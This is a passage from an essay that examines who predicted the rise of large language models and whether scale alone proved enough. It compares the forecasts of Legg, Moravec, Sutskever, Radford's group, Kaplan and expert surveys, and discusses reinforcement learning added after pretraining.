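Whether Legg proves right depends partly on the meaning of "human-level", which he called a rather vague term in 2011. He has since split the idea into minimal and full AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, and full AGI also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. He gave minimal AGI even odds by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. In November 2026, Digg reported that he had raised his estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 to about 65 per cent. It is impressive that he has kept almost the same date for more than fifteen years, but the date now refers to minimal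 AGI, the easier of the two targets.

### Legg's "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019

In the same blog post, Legg expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. He expected it to have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, all essentially learned rather than programmed in, and to solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

| Item | What existed at the end of 2019 | Met? |
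|---|---|---|
| Vision | Networks trained on labelled photographs could name the objects in new ones about as accurately as people on a standard test | Yes |
| Sound | Networks trained on recordings and transcripts could turn speech into text | Yes |
| Movement | OpenAI's robot hand could turn a Rubik's Cube, but a conventional program chose the moves, and the hand finished only about one in five of the hardest scrambles | Partly |
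| Language | GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs | Yes |
| New problems | GPT-2 could attempt tasks nobody had trained it for, usually badly | Partly |
| All in one system | Nothing | No |

Researchers had most of the parts, and had trained nearly all of them from data, as Legg expected. Nobody had put them together, and it isn't clear that anyone had seriously tried. The closest system was Gato, a single transformer trained on 604 tasks, which DeepMind announced in May 2022. It could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It didn't process sound, and it needed extra training to do well on most new tasks, so Legg's forecast was at least two and a half years early. Like GPT-2, Gato learned mainly by predicting the next item in recorded sequences, though many of the recordings came from agents that had learned by reward.

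Legg said little about language in his forecast, listing "basic language abilities" as one of four skills and giving it no special place. In 2009 he had expected generative models to do the cortex's job, and the ones he named were deep belief networks, temporal graphical models, liquid computation and slow feature analysis. He was right about the general kind of model, but modern language models use none of these four.

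His forecasts for hardware were closer. In 2009 he expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10^18 operations a second by 2020. Japan's Fugaku led the official ranking in 2020 with about 0.4 × 10^18, and the American machine Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022. He also expected 10^20 before 2030. The official benchmark requires high-precision arithmetic, and the record on it in late 2025 was about 1.8 × 10^18. But neural networks can work with much lower precision, and at low precision the cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips that Elon Musk's company xAI built in 2024 can do about 10^20.

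### Moravec and the growth of hardware

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar argument more than a decade before Legg. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated how much computing a brain does, using the one part of it that engineers had roughly managed to copy.

He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

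Moravec's extrapolation from the retina to the whole brain is crude, because it assumes that all brain tissue does as much computation for its size as the retina. He checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the two evenly matched. But nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply, so the check adds little.

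Moravec then estimated when that much computing would be cheap. Supercomputers in 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his target, but he thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when physicists needed it. He thought AI would have to wait until that much computing cost about $1,000, which he projected would happen in the 2020s if the trends of the time continued. Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also started from estimates of the brain's processing power and made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century.

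Moravec forecast hardware prices very accurately. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. It does about 10^14 floating-point calculations a second. A floating-point calculation is not quite the same as an instruction, and a graphics card still needs a computer around it, but these differences are small for a forecast made 27 years earlier.

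He had less to say about the software the machines would run. Branwen counts him among the diehards who believed in neural networks, but he was vaguer in this paper. He wrote that learning would matter more as computers grew more powerful, and his estimate for the brain assumed efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons. He did foresee one feature of how language models reach their users. He thought large computers "at the factory", perhaps with 1,000 times the power of the one inside a robot, would process huge training sets, and their owners would then copy the results into many smaller machines.

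That passage fits GPT-3 surprisingly well. A computer running at 10^14 operations a second, Moravec's estimate for the human brain, would need about 100 years for GPT-3's training run. A factory machine 1,000 times as powerful would need about five weeks.

Moravec was wrong about the order in which machines would gain abilities. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that rising computer power was slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected machines to talk as intelligently as anyone on any subject once the water had covered the highest peaks. But in 2022 ChatGPT could converse on almost any subject, while robots still couldn't reliably fold laundry.

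### The precursors at Google and Baidu

Between 2015 and 2017 researchers at other companies published most of the ingredients of the scaling view for text, a little at a time.

In November 2015 Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google proposed training a recurrent network on unlabelled text, then using its parameters as the starting point for a second task, such as classifying film reviews. In the first stage, which they called "pretraining", the network learned either to predict the next word or to reproduce a passage it had read. Both methods helped a great deal, and reproducing the passage helped slightly more. GPT-1, in 2018, used the same approach with next-word prediction and a transformer.

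Three months later Rafal Jozefowicz, Noam Shazeer and three colleagues at Google published a study of how far language models could go. They trained their best single network, which had about a billion parameters, for three weeks on 32 graphics chips. On a standard collection of a billion words, it reduced uncertainty about the next word from the equivalent of a choice among 51 equally likely words to a choice among 30. They found that their best models were the largest they could fit into memory. They wrote that a good language model learns some of the knowledge in its text, and that this might help with answering questions, translating and summarising, all of which GPT-2 later attempted.

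Their run came more than two years before GPT-1 and used about as much compute, about 1 petaflop/s-day each by the same rough method. But they measured only how well the network predicted words, so they could not have found what Radford's team found. Jozefowicz moved to OpenAI and, with two others, wrote its 2017 work on sentiment.

In January 2017 Shazeer and others at Google built much larger networks, made up of thousands of small sub-networks called experts. For each word, a controller chose a few experts to use. Prediction improved as they added experts, up to about 65,000, and then got slightly worse. The largest network had about 137 billion parameters, not far short of GPT-3's 175 billion, but it used only a small fraction of them for each word, so its compute per word was far lower than GPT-3's. Still, some people at Google plainly did not find very large language models absurd.

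In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu trained networks of many sizes on growing amounts of data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In each area the error fell along a power law as the data grew. Better designs lowered the whole curve but didn't seem to make it steeper, so a better design had the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, date the modern era of scaling laws from this work and that of Kaplan and colleagues.

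In 2019 Hestness and two co-authors used such curves to forecast how much data sets and models would have to grow to pass human-level accuracy and reach targets that experts had set. They calculated that data sets would have to grow by a factor of 33 to 971 and models by a factor of 6.6 to 456, depending on the task. GPT-3 was 117 times as large as GPT-2. But language modelling was only one of the areas they studied, and they didn't single it out as a route to general ability.

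### What OpenAI's researchers put on record

The earliest relevant document by anyone who later worked at OpenAI is a 2011 paper on generating text with recurrent networks, which Sutskever wrote as a doctoral student with James Martens and Geoffrey Hinton. They trained a network for five days on eight graphics processors to predict the next character. In the closing discussion, they suggested that a much larger network, with millions of units and billions of connections, might do far better by brute force alone.

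The 2011 remark is stronger evidence for Sutskever's foresight than his best-known statement about conviction, which he made much later, because in 2011 he named text prediction and said that size might be enough. The claim is limited, though. The three were talking about better text generation, and his 2016 email to Musk shows that he still thought AI as a whole was missing key ideas.

Amodei and many colleagues at Baidu co-wrote *Deep Speech 2*, a December 2015 paper on recognising English and Mandarin speech. They found that each tenfold increase in training data cut the error rate by about 40 per cent. This supports his later account that he saw regular improvement at Baidu. He published nothing before GPT-2 that singled out language models as the thing to scale.

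Radford's group said the most about text. In April 2017 they published a network that had learned to detect sentiment, and wrote that they expected this result to be a general property of certain large networks trained to predict the next step in their inputs. When OpenAI announced GPT-1 in June 2018, its researchers pointed out that they had used little hardware and text, and that better text prediction had gone along with better results on other tasks. They concluded that there was a lot of room to improve by adding compute and data. They also listed drawbacks, including limits on what a model can learn about the world from text alone.

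This was eight months before GPT-2, and it comes close to stating what OpenAI did next. But the researchers didn't name any ability that a larger model would have, or say how large it would need to be.

In the GPT-2 paper of February 2019, Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough language model would begin to perform the tasks that people demonstrate in ordinary writing, because doing them helps it predict the text. They trained four models, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and reported that performance across tasks rose steadily with each multiplication in size. This trend was more useful for predicting GPT-3 than the fall in loss, since it concerned tasks that people care about. But it covered only a little more than a tenfold range in size, and GPT-3 was about 100 times larger than the largest of the four models.

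Kaplan and colleagues then published the scaling law in January 2020, and it predicted GPT-3's loss to within about 2 per cent. They deserve the most credit for a quantitative forecast. Several of them also worked on GPT-3, so they spent money on the strength of their own forecast.

### The 2016 expert survey

Grace's survey went to researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and about a fifth of them answered. It asked when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article in the magazine *Asterisk*, the writer Scott Alexander compared the answers with what had happened since. He found that the median expert had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and had got others, such as poker and school essays, right to the year. Only one result fell outside the experts' 90 per cent range. They had been nearly sure that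 AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds by then, but it had not.

Grace repeated the survey with the same questions in the summer of 2022. Nine milestones had been met by then or were met soon afterwards, and the new respondents gave dates that were too late for all nine. For eight of them, the actual date fell outside the respondents' 90 per cent range.

| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Achieved |
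|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a simple sorting program in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer factual questions that are easy to look up, better than an expert | 2021 | 2026 or 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
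| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | by 2026 |

The last row goes beyond Alexander's article, which came out before that milestone was met. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, after mathematicians had tried to prove it for 167 years. The 2016 median was therefore at least 40 years too late, by far the largest miss in the survey.

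The 2022 respondents did badly even on milestones that had already been met, though they may have been confused to find those on the list. ChatGPT is a cleaner test because it came out about three months after the survey closed. Alexander's judges ruled that it met five new milestones, which the respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that the 2016 panel was partly lucky. Respondents seem to have put easy-sounding things about three years away, medium ones five to ten years away and hard ones about fifty, and to have done much the same six years later. The expected date for the typical milestone moved back three years between the two surveys. "A few years away" happened to be about right for the language milestones in 2016, but not in 2022.

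The forecasts also depended heavily on how the questions were worded. The respondents who gave 2061 for machines doing every task gave 2138 when Grace asked about automating every occupation, though she had meant the two as versions of the same question. Experts with a worked-out model of AI progress wouldn't change their forecast by 77 years because the wording changed. So the 2016 panel named abilities and put good dates on several of them, which is more than Legg or anyone at OpenAI had done, but probably without much idea of how AI would acquire them.

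### Who foresaw what

Scored on dated documents alone, the record looks like this. "Partly" means a vague or narrow version of the forecast.

| Who and when | Neural networks win | Date | Text prediction as the route | Abilities | Quantity | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Hardware only | No |
| Legg, 2009–2011 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Hardware only | On agents |
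| Sutskever, 2011–2018 | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | A little |
| Amodei, 2015–2018 | Yes | No | No | No | Speech only | No |
| Dai, Le, Jozefowicz and Shazeer at Google, 2015–2017 | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | Some |
| Expert survey, 2016 | Not asked | Yes | Not asked | Yes | No | No |
| Radford's group, 2017–2019 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | A little |
| Hestness and colleagues, 2017–2019 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
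| Kaplan and colleagues, with the GPT-3 team, 2020 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Nobody both gave a date for advanced AI and named text prediction as the route to it. Those who gave dates had worked from the growth of computing, which doesn't show what the computers will run. Those who named text prediction had worked from experiments and had no particular reason to discuss a date such as 2028.

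The abilities column is the weakest, which fits what Branwen found straight after GPT-3. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen asks whether anyone predicted "quantitatively, that this would happen where it did", and answers, "Not that I know of." Taken literally, this answer is too strong, because Kaplan and colleagues had forecast the loss. It seems right about a model learning a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which is what most people mean by GPT-3's arrival. Brown and colleagues hypothesised that this ability would grow with size, but they published the hypothesis together with the result.

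GPT-3 surprised Branwen too. In the essay, Branwen wrote of the believers in scaling, "I have to admit, I was wrong and they were right". Few other commentators on GPT-3 were as frank about their own past predictions.

### Was it easy to predict?

This admission is hard to reconcile with Branwen's claim in the same essay that the decade's progress was "unsurprising and easily predicted" for anyone who listened to the right people. Others go further and say that anyone who read enough abstracts and kept guessing which papers would hold up could have predicted each shift in deep learning.

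There is a decent case that language model progress was foreseeable from 2017 onwards. By the end of that year, public papers had shown that pretraining on text helped with other tasks (Dai and Le), that the best language models were the largest (Jozefowicz and colleagues), that networks with over 100 billion parameters were possible (Shazeer and colleagues), that a network could learn about sentiment by predicting the text of reviews (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever), and that error fell along a smooth curve as data grew (Hestness and colleagues). Together, these results come close to the scaling view.

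But somebody choosing those five papers today already knows which ones mattered. A reader in 2017 would have found them among thousands of others, many of them promising, about learning to learn, external memories, image generators and new kinds of network. Google's researchers knew their own results better than anyone reading the abstracts, and Google still did not train a GPT-3. Branwen noted that five months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, no other organisation had published a conventional model larger than Microsoft's, which had 17 billion parameters.

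Branwen is also a direct counterexample. The draft essay *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* explains that Branwen came to see deep learning as a possible path to AGI through "years of reading Arxiv and following the trends", with occasional jolts such as AlphaGo. Branwen had probably read more abstracts than almost anyone, and this was enough to expect that networks would keep improving, but not to expect GPT-3.

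The draft also explains why progress was so hard to foresee earlier. Neural networks are very general, so they do worst on small computers, where researchers get better results by building in human knowledge. The general method loses these early comparisons and then its funding, which makes it look even more hopeless. Branwen couldn't recall any graph of neural network performance that should have changed a sceptic's mind in those years, though Moravec had a good graph of the price of computing.

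People who say they found progress easy to predict rarely have records of their predictions. One of them admitted in an online discussion to deliberately keeping most predictions off the record and to losing a bet on how strong AlphaGo would be. This person claimed to have known which families of methods would work but not how much compute they would need, which is a weaker and much more believable claim.

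Forecasters have done somewhat worse on AI than on other subjects when their predictions are scored. On the forecasting site Metaculus, according to figures that Alexander cites, users beat a simple statistical baseline by 0.88 points on 56 questions about AI, compared with 1.25 points on all 1,373 questions, though the AI questions may simply have been harder. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These forecasters had access to the scaling laws and years of published research.

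The best evidence on the limits of foresight comes from researchers who had good reason to advertise their own foresight. Olsson, Amodei and colleagues, including Kaplan, McCandlish and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, wrote *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) two years after their forecast of the loss had come true. They wrote that large models combine a predictable loss with unpredictable specific abilities, a combination they called paradoxical. A careful reader in 2018 could reasonably have expected much better language models within a few years, but would have had to guess what those models could do.

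## Whether scale alone proved enough

GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, so it continued whatever text it was given. Given a question, it might answer, or it might add more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers went on to build larger models, but from 2022 they also trained them further after pretraining, increasingly with reinforcement learning. How well the scaling view has held up depends on how much of the later progress came from this extra training, and on whether the extra training was itself a kind of scaling.

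### What developers added to pretraining

Tuning on human feedback came first. It grew out of the method that Legg, Amodei and others had published in 2017, and in early 2022 OpenAI described how it had used the method to turn GPT-3 into a model named InstructGPT:

1. People wrote good answers to a sample of requests, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them.
2. The model wrote several answers to each of many other requests, people ranked the answers, and a second model learned to predict the rankings.
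3. The first model answered more requests, the second model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

The last step of tuning the 175-billion-parameter version took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2 per cent of what GPT-3's pretraining had taken. OpenAI's human judges preferred answers from a tuned model with only 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3. For following instructions, a little of the right training helped more than making the model over a hundred times larger. But nearly all of the tuned model's knowledge probably came from pretraining.

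Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers followed in 2024. That September OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning model" that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Developers train such models on maths problems with known solutions and programming tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem many times, a computer marks the attempts, and training makes the steps in successful ones more likely. Nobody has to judge the working, so developers can repeat this on as many problems as they can collect.

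The Chinese company DeepSeek published its version of the recipe in January 2025. To make a model named R1-Zero, it applied this training directly to a pretrained model, without showing it any worked solutions written by people. The model's score on AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American school students, rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent. DeepSeek later said the reinforcement learning for R1, the model it released for general use, cost $294,000, compared with roughly $6 million for the pretrained model it was built on. But the approach brought no meaningful gain on the contest when DeepSeek's researchers tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters.

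Random play almost never earned DQN a point in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and a network that writes random characters will likewise almost never solve a contest problem. Pretraining makes some of a model's attempts succeed, which gives reinforcement learning something to reinforce. This may be why the size of the pretrained model mattered.

Agents use a language model in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a piece of code, and ordinary software carries it out. The result goes back to the model, which writes the next command. Developers also train agents by reward, in practice environments built for the purpose. Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that he had heard every company had teams that did nothing but produce new environments.

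OpenAI had tried something similar in 2016 with Universe, and soon set it aside. In January 2025 it released Operator, an agent that used websites through a screen, keyboard and mouse. Operator started from GPT-4o, which had already learned from text and images what a search box is for, while an agent in Universe had to find that out by clicking.

### Whether anyone described the mixture in advance

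DeepMind had trained AlphaGo in the same order in 2016. It first learned to predict human experts' moves from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself for reward. A year later AlphaGo Zero became stronger without using any human games, which made human data seem unnecessary for a good learner. Learning without human games works in Go because even a game between two random players ends with a winner, so there is always something to learn from, which isn't the case in mathematics or office work.

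Legg's 2009 design, which put generative models on top of a reinforcement learning system, was also close in outline, but he did not picture those models learning from text on the internet. Brown and colleagues suggested additions in the GPT-3 paper, but these did not include having the model write out its reasoning and rewarding it for correct answers.

In September 2020 Sutskever and Stanislas Polu, also at OpenAI, came closest to that. They trained a GPT-style model to write formal proofs and used a proof checker to verify which attempts had worked. They suggested that the system could keep improving by training on its own successful proofs. Their suggestion covered only theorem proving and came after GPT-3, but it is a better forecast of the reasoning models than anything else in the dated record. People at both laboratories had therefore described most of the parts, but nobody seems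 to have said before GPT-3 that they would be combined in this order, or that the last one would matter so much.

### Whether the additions count as scaling

Believers in scaling can reply that developers also got the later gains by adding compute. OpenAI reported that o1's mathematics scores rose steadily as it multiplied the compute for reinforcement learning, and also rose when it let the model think for longer on each question. In July 2025 Musk's company xAI showed a chart in which reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 used about as much compute as pretraining. Sutskever told Patel that, judging by Twitter posts, developers now used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. His claim is hearsay, but it fits xAI's chart. For InstructGPT, reinforcement learning had used less than 2 per cent as much compute as pretraining.

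He also explained where the compute goes. In the simplest version of this training, a model may take thousands of steps to produce a solution, and it learns nothing until the solution is marked. If an attempt runs to 10,000 tokens and is marked only right or wrong, the mark carries at most one bit of information. In pretraining, the same 10,000 tokens would give the model 10,000 predictions to correct.

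Amodei can claim some consistency here, since by his own account his 2017 memo listed earning reward for reaching a goal among the objectives worth scaling. Gwern Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from 2022, is a better public record. Branwen expected that having models write out their reasoning would keep producing striking gains, and that language models, search and more compute might bring automated theorem proving close to a sudden jump. Both forecasts look very good now. Branwen also expected the big companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, and later called this the essay's most important wrong prediction.

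If scaling means putting more compute into whatever works, then AlphaGo Zero and Agent57 were scaling too, and the scaling view no longer differs from what DeepMind was doing all along. The 2020 version of the view concerned one specific recipe, to which Kaplan and colleagues had fitted a formula. Patel told Sutskever that he knew of no comparably clean relationship for reinforcement learning. Sutskever answered that he wouldn't call the new work scaling, and that the useful question was whether people could find a more productive way to use their compute.

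### Where the gains of 2025 and 2026 came from

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index of ability. Since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason with reinforcement learning appeared, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. The 8-point difference may not be due to reinforcement learning alone, because developers have put their best efforts into reasoning models, and those models also use more compute on each question.

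For *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues gathered scores on six tests for about 7,000 versions of language models released between 2022 and 2026. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated a ceiling, the score that only about one model in fifty exceeded after whatever further training its developers had given it. They fitted the ceilings to earlier models and checked them against later ones.

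The ceiling, meaning the best score reached with a given amount of pretraining compute, hardly moved on four of the tests, including two sets of difficult exam questions, even though developers had new tuning methods each year. It kept rising on hard competition mathematics. Untuned models were close to the ceiling on tests of knowledge, but well below it on mathematics and on following instructions. With 10^24 operations of pretraining, about three times as many as GPT-3 used, the ceiling was 83 per cent on the instruction test and 54 per cent on the mathematics.

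This is some of the best evidence on the question because it separates the effect of pretraining compute from the effect of what came later. But Zhang and colleagues mostly studied models that anyone can download, which are not the strongest, and they counted only pretraining compute. We can't tell from their figures whether the best mathematics scores rose because of cleverer methods, better data or more compute for reinforcement learning.

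Google's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend on the company's internal index of ability. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google credited more compute and greater organisational investment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI had automated some parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end. Google's explanation fits the view of the scaling group at OpenAI, whose work DeepMind's founders had once dismissed as brute force.

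It explains less than it seems to, because Google was accounting for the amount by which Argon beat the trend, and the trend itself presumably rests on better methods as well as more compute. Google also didn't break down the compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Then, on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing abilities, by which he meant AI systems that help researchers design, train and debug their successors (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both statements could be true if AI does a lot of the work while people remain the bottleneck. But a safety report and an interview about faster product releases also have different audiences, and the report is more careful.

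Pretraining also continues. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in July 2026 that it had begun its most ambitious pretraining run yet, for Gemini 4, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

Combining large-scale text prediction with reinforcement learning has better support than either bet alone. Pretraining compute seems to determine most of what a model knows, and training on problems with checkable answers greatly improves its reasoning. Scaling up text prediction was not enough to produce the systems of 2026, and nobody has produced them by reinforcement learning from scratch, which is roughly the approach DeepMind's early work on games had pointed towards.

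### Sutskever's return to research

Sutskever thinks the field has already changed course. He told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. Companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk investment in which more data and compute were sure to bring some return. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

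Sutskever's main complaint was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. He suspects that companies inadvertently design their reinforcement learning around the tests they want to do well on. He compared the result to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a gifted student who practised for 100 hours.

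He also argued that people learn by a better method, and don't just start with better innate abilities. Evolution could have prepared people to see and walk, which their ancestors did for hundreds of millions of years, but not to do mathematics or programming, which are too recent. People still learn these reliably from few examples, so their general way of learning must be better than that of today's models. He said he had opinions about what the missing principle was, but would not discuss them.

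Sutskever did discuss one idea from reinforcement learning, the value function, which estimates during a task how well things are going. Temporal-difference learning, which Hassabis and colleagues presented as their best link between AI and the brain, trains such estimates. Sutskever expected value functions to make training more efficient, though he thought anything they could do was possible without them, only more slowly.

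His position is closer to his 2016 email to Musk, in which he wrote that key ideas were still missing, than to his statements about conviction. He also has an interest in it, because his company has less compute than its competitors. It had raised $3 billion, far less than they had, and he argued that this was enough because proving a new idea doesn't require the largest computers. That is a fair point, since no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 graphics chips.

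Progress did not stall in the year after the interview, contrary to one reading of his remarks. VentureBeat reported that by November 2026 AI systems had helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis. His narrower claim, that models need far more practice than people to learn something new, doesn't depend on how high the models score.

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis rejected Sutskever's view that the age of research had been interrupted, saying "we never left the age of research", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026).

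### What "The Bitter Lesson" argues

Believers in scaling often cite Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) as an early statement of their view. When it came out, a month after GPT-2, Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, worked at both the University of Alberta and DeepMind, as Michael Nielsen noted in his comments on the essay.

Sutton argued that researchers plan as if the compute available to them were fixed, in which case the way to improve a program is to put human knowledge into it. But the cost of computing falls exponentially, so in slightly more time than a typical project takes, researchers have vastly more compute. He observed that building in knowledge always helps in the short run and pleases the researcher, but that progress later levels off and the breakthrough eventually comes from a general method that can use the extra compute.

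Sutton gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by massive search, which means trying out many possibilities. This dismayed researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of chess. In the 1970s, speech systems based on statistics beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. He concluded that the two methods that seem to scale without limit are search and learning.

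Sutton's argument supports large-scale computation but doesn't single out text prediction, and he never mentions language models. His second conclusion was that the contents of minds are too complex to build in, so researchers should build only methods that let a machine find things out. He wanted agents that can discover as people do, not agents "which contain what we have discovered".

Someone could fairly use Sutton's argument for or against language models. Text prediction is a general learning method, nobody writes rules of grammar into GPT-3, and Sutton praised speech systems for learning from huge training sets. But the internet is a record of what people have already discovered, and a model trained only to predict that record absorbs their discoveries without having to make any. By that standard, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked is closer to what he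 was asking for.

Sutton's essay is also a problem for the early DeepMind view. He warned that "building in how we think we think" fails in the long run, and a plan to supply the brain's abilities one module at a time comes close to doing that. The warning doesn't apply to experience replay and temporal-difference learning, since both are ways of learning and contain no knowledge of any particular game, but a separate component for each missing ability is harder to defend.

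Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. He now thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to the summary of an interview in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Nobody could measure this, so the figure is best read as "an important part, but well under half". He objects that today's models largely stop learning after training. He thinks the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent must constantly update its picture of the world.

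Branwen predicted in a 2022 essay that large models would learn continually as a natural result of scale, if developers simply kept training them. According to a note added to the essay in 2025, research still strongly supports this, but nobody uses it in practice. This is one of the few disagreements here that a developer could settle by experiment, by continuing to train a very large model on new material for a year and measuring how much it forgot.

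### Hassabis on the physical world, and Legg's forecast

Hassabis, who had moved from chief executive of DeepMind to its chair by August 2026, according to 肖 (2026) in *谷歌AI人事动荡*, no longer doubts that language models work. In January he rejected the idea that transformers are a dead end, but he thinks text alone will not reach AGI. The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years* quotes him from an on-stage interview with Semafor's Reed Albergotti at the Cannes Lions advertising festival in June 2026. He said that a full AGI must also "understand the physical world around you", and that robots and assistants on smart glasses would certainly need this.

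A month earlier he had told Semafor that models which generate video could be the key to general-purpose robots and to AGI, and that he could imagine a system planning in pictures instead of text. He had long been interested in imagination and planning, but in 2010 he expected a machine to understand the world by acting in it. A video model learns mostly as GPT-3 did, by predicting recorded data.

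His claim about text depends largely on what AGI means. In an interview transcript posted by Versolexis, Hassabis defines it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. Those include catching balls and finding the way around a kitchen, so a text-only system would fail almost automatically. If AGI meant a system that could do most office work, the claim would need a separate argument, and recent results in mathematics show how far a system can go without a body. It is also hard to find anyone defending text alone. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues proposed adding images, and leading models have accepted them for years.

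Lyall reports in *Why AGI is closer than it looks* that Hassabis thinks scaling alone is unlikely to be enough. He expects AGI to need one or two more breakthroughs, with today's large models still at its core. Hassabis told Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy* that continual learning "has not been cracked yet", and he also wants better memory. Both were on the list he published with his neuroscience colleagues in 2017. He has changed his mind about language but still holds most of his other reservations.

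Legg's forecasts don't depend on which method produces AGI. His latest, from November 2026, is a provisional 65 per cent chance of minimal AGI before 2028. Hassabis says in the Versolexis transcript that Legg's estimate of about 20 years, which he extrapolated from compute and algorithms when they founded DeepMind, is on track.

The Decoder reports that Legg's test for minimal AGI would require a system to perform every cognitive task that people typically can. Teams with full access to its inner workings would then have to search for weak points for months and find none. A model that replaces one bug with another and then brings back the first would fail early. If Legg holds to that test, his 65 per cent estimate is a confident bet that somebody will fix the problem Sutskever described, by scale or by a new idea, in little more than a year.

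## How merging the two bets distorts credit

Readers will take Legg's 65 per cent estimate more seriously if they think he has been right before, and he has been right about some things. But if everyone who believed early in neural networks gets equal credit for their success, Legg's dates, Hassabis's doubts about text and Amodei's belief in scale will wrongly look equally well tested.

Some people who argue about credit want to honour those who went against their field, some want to reward sound reasoning, and others care only about who turned out to be right.

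### Credit for beating the consensus

The first argument for sharing the credit is that neural networks used to look unpromising. In a 2023 online comment, Branwen recalled that around 2008 even Schmidhuber, an energetic promoter of his own laboratory, had little to show beyond winning a contest at recognising handwritten digits. Branwen already thought it obvious that neural networks could reach general intelligence, because human brains are neural networks, but that seemed extremely far off. Legg, Hassabis and Sutskever went against almost the whole field by building careers or companies on neural networks at that time.

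The scepticism lasted, too. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *On being wrong about AI* that the progress has been almost entirely empirical, and that he "updated, hard" during the pandemic, once he saw the evidence. Sutskever and DeepMind's founders made up their minds when there was far less evidence.

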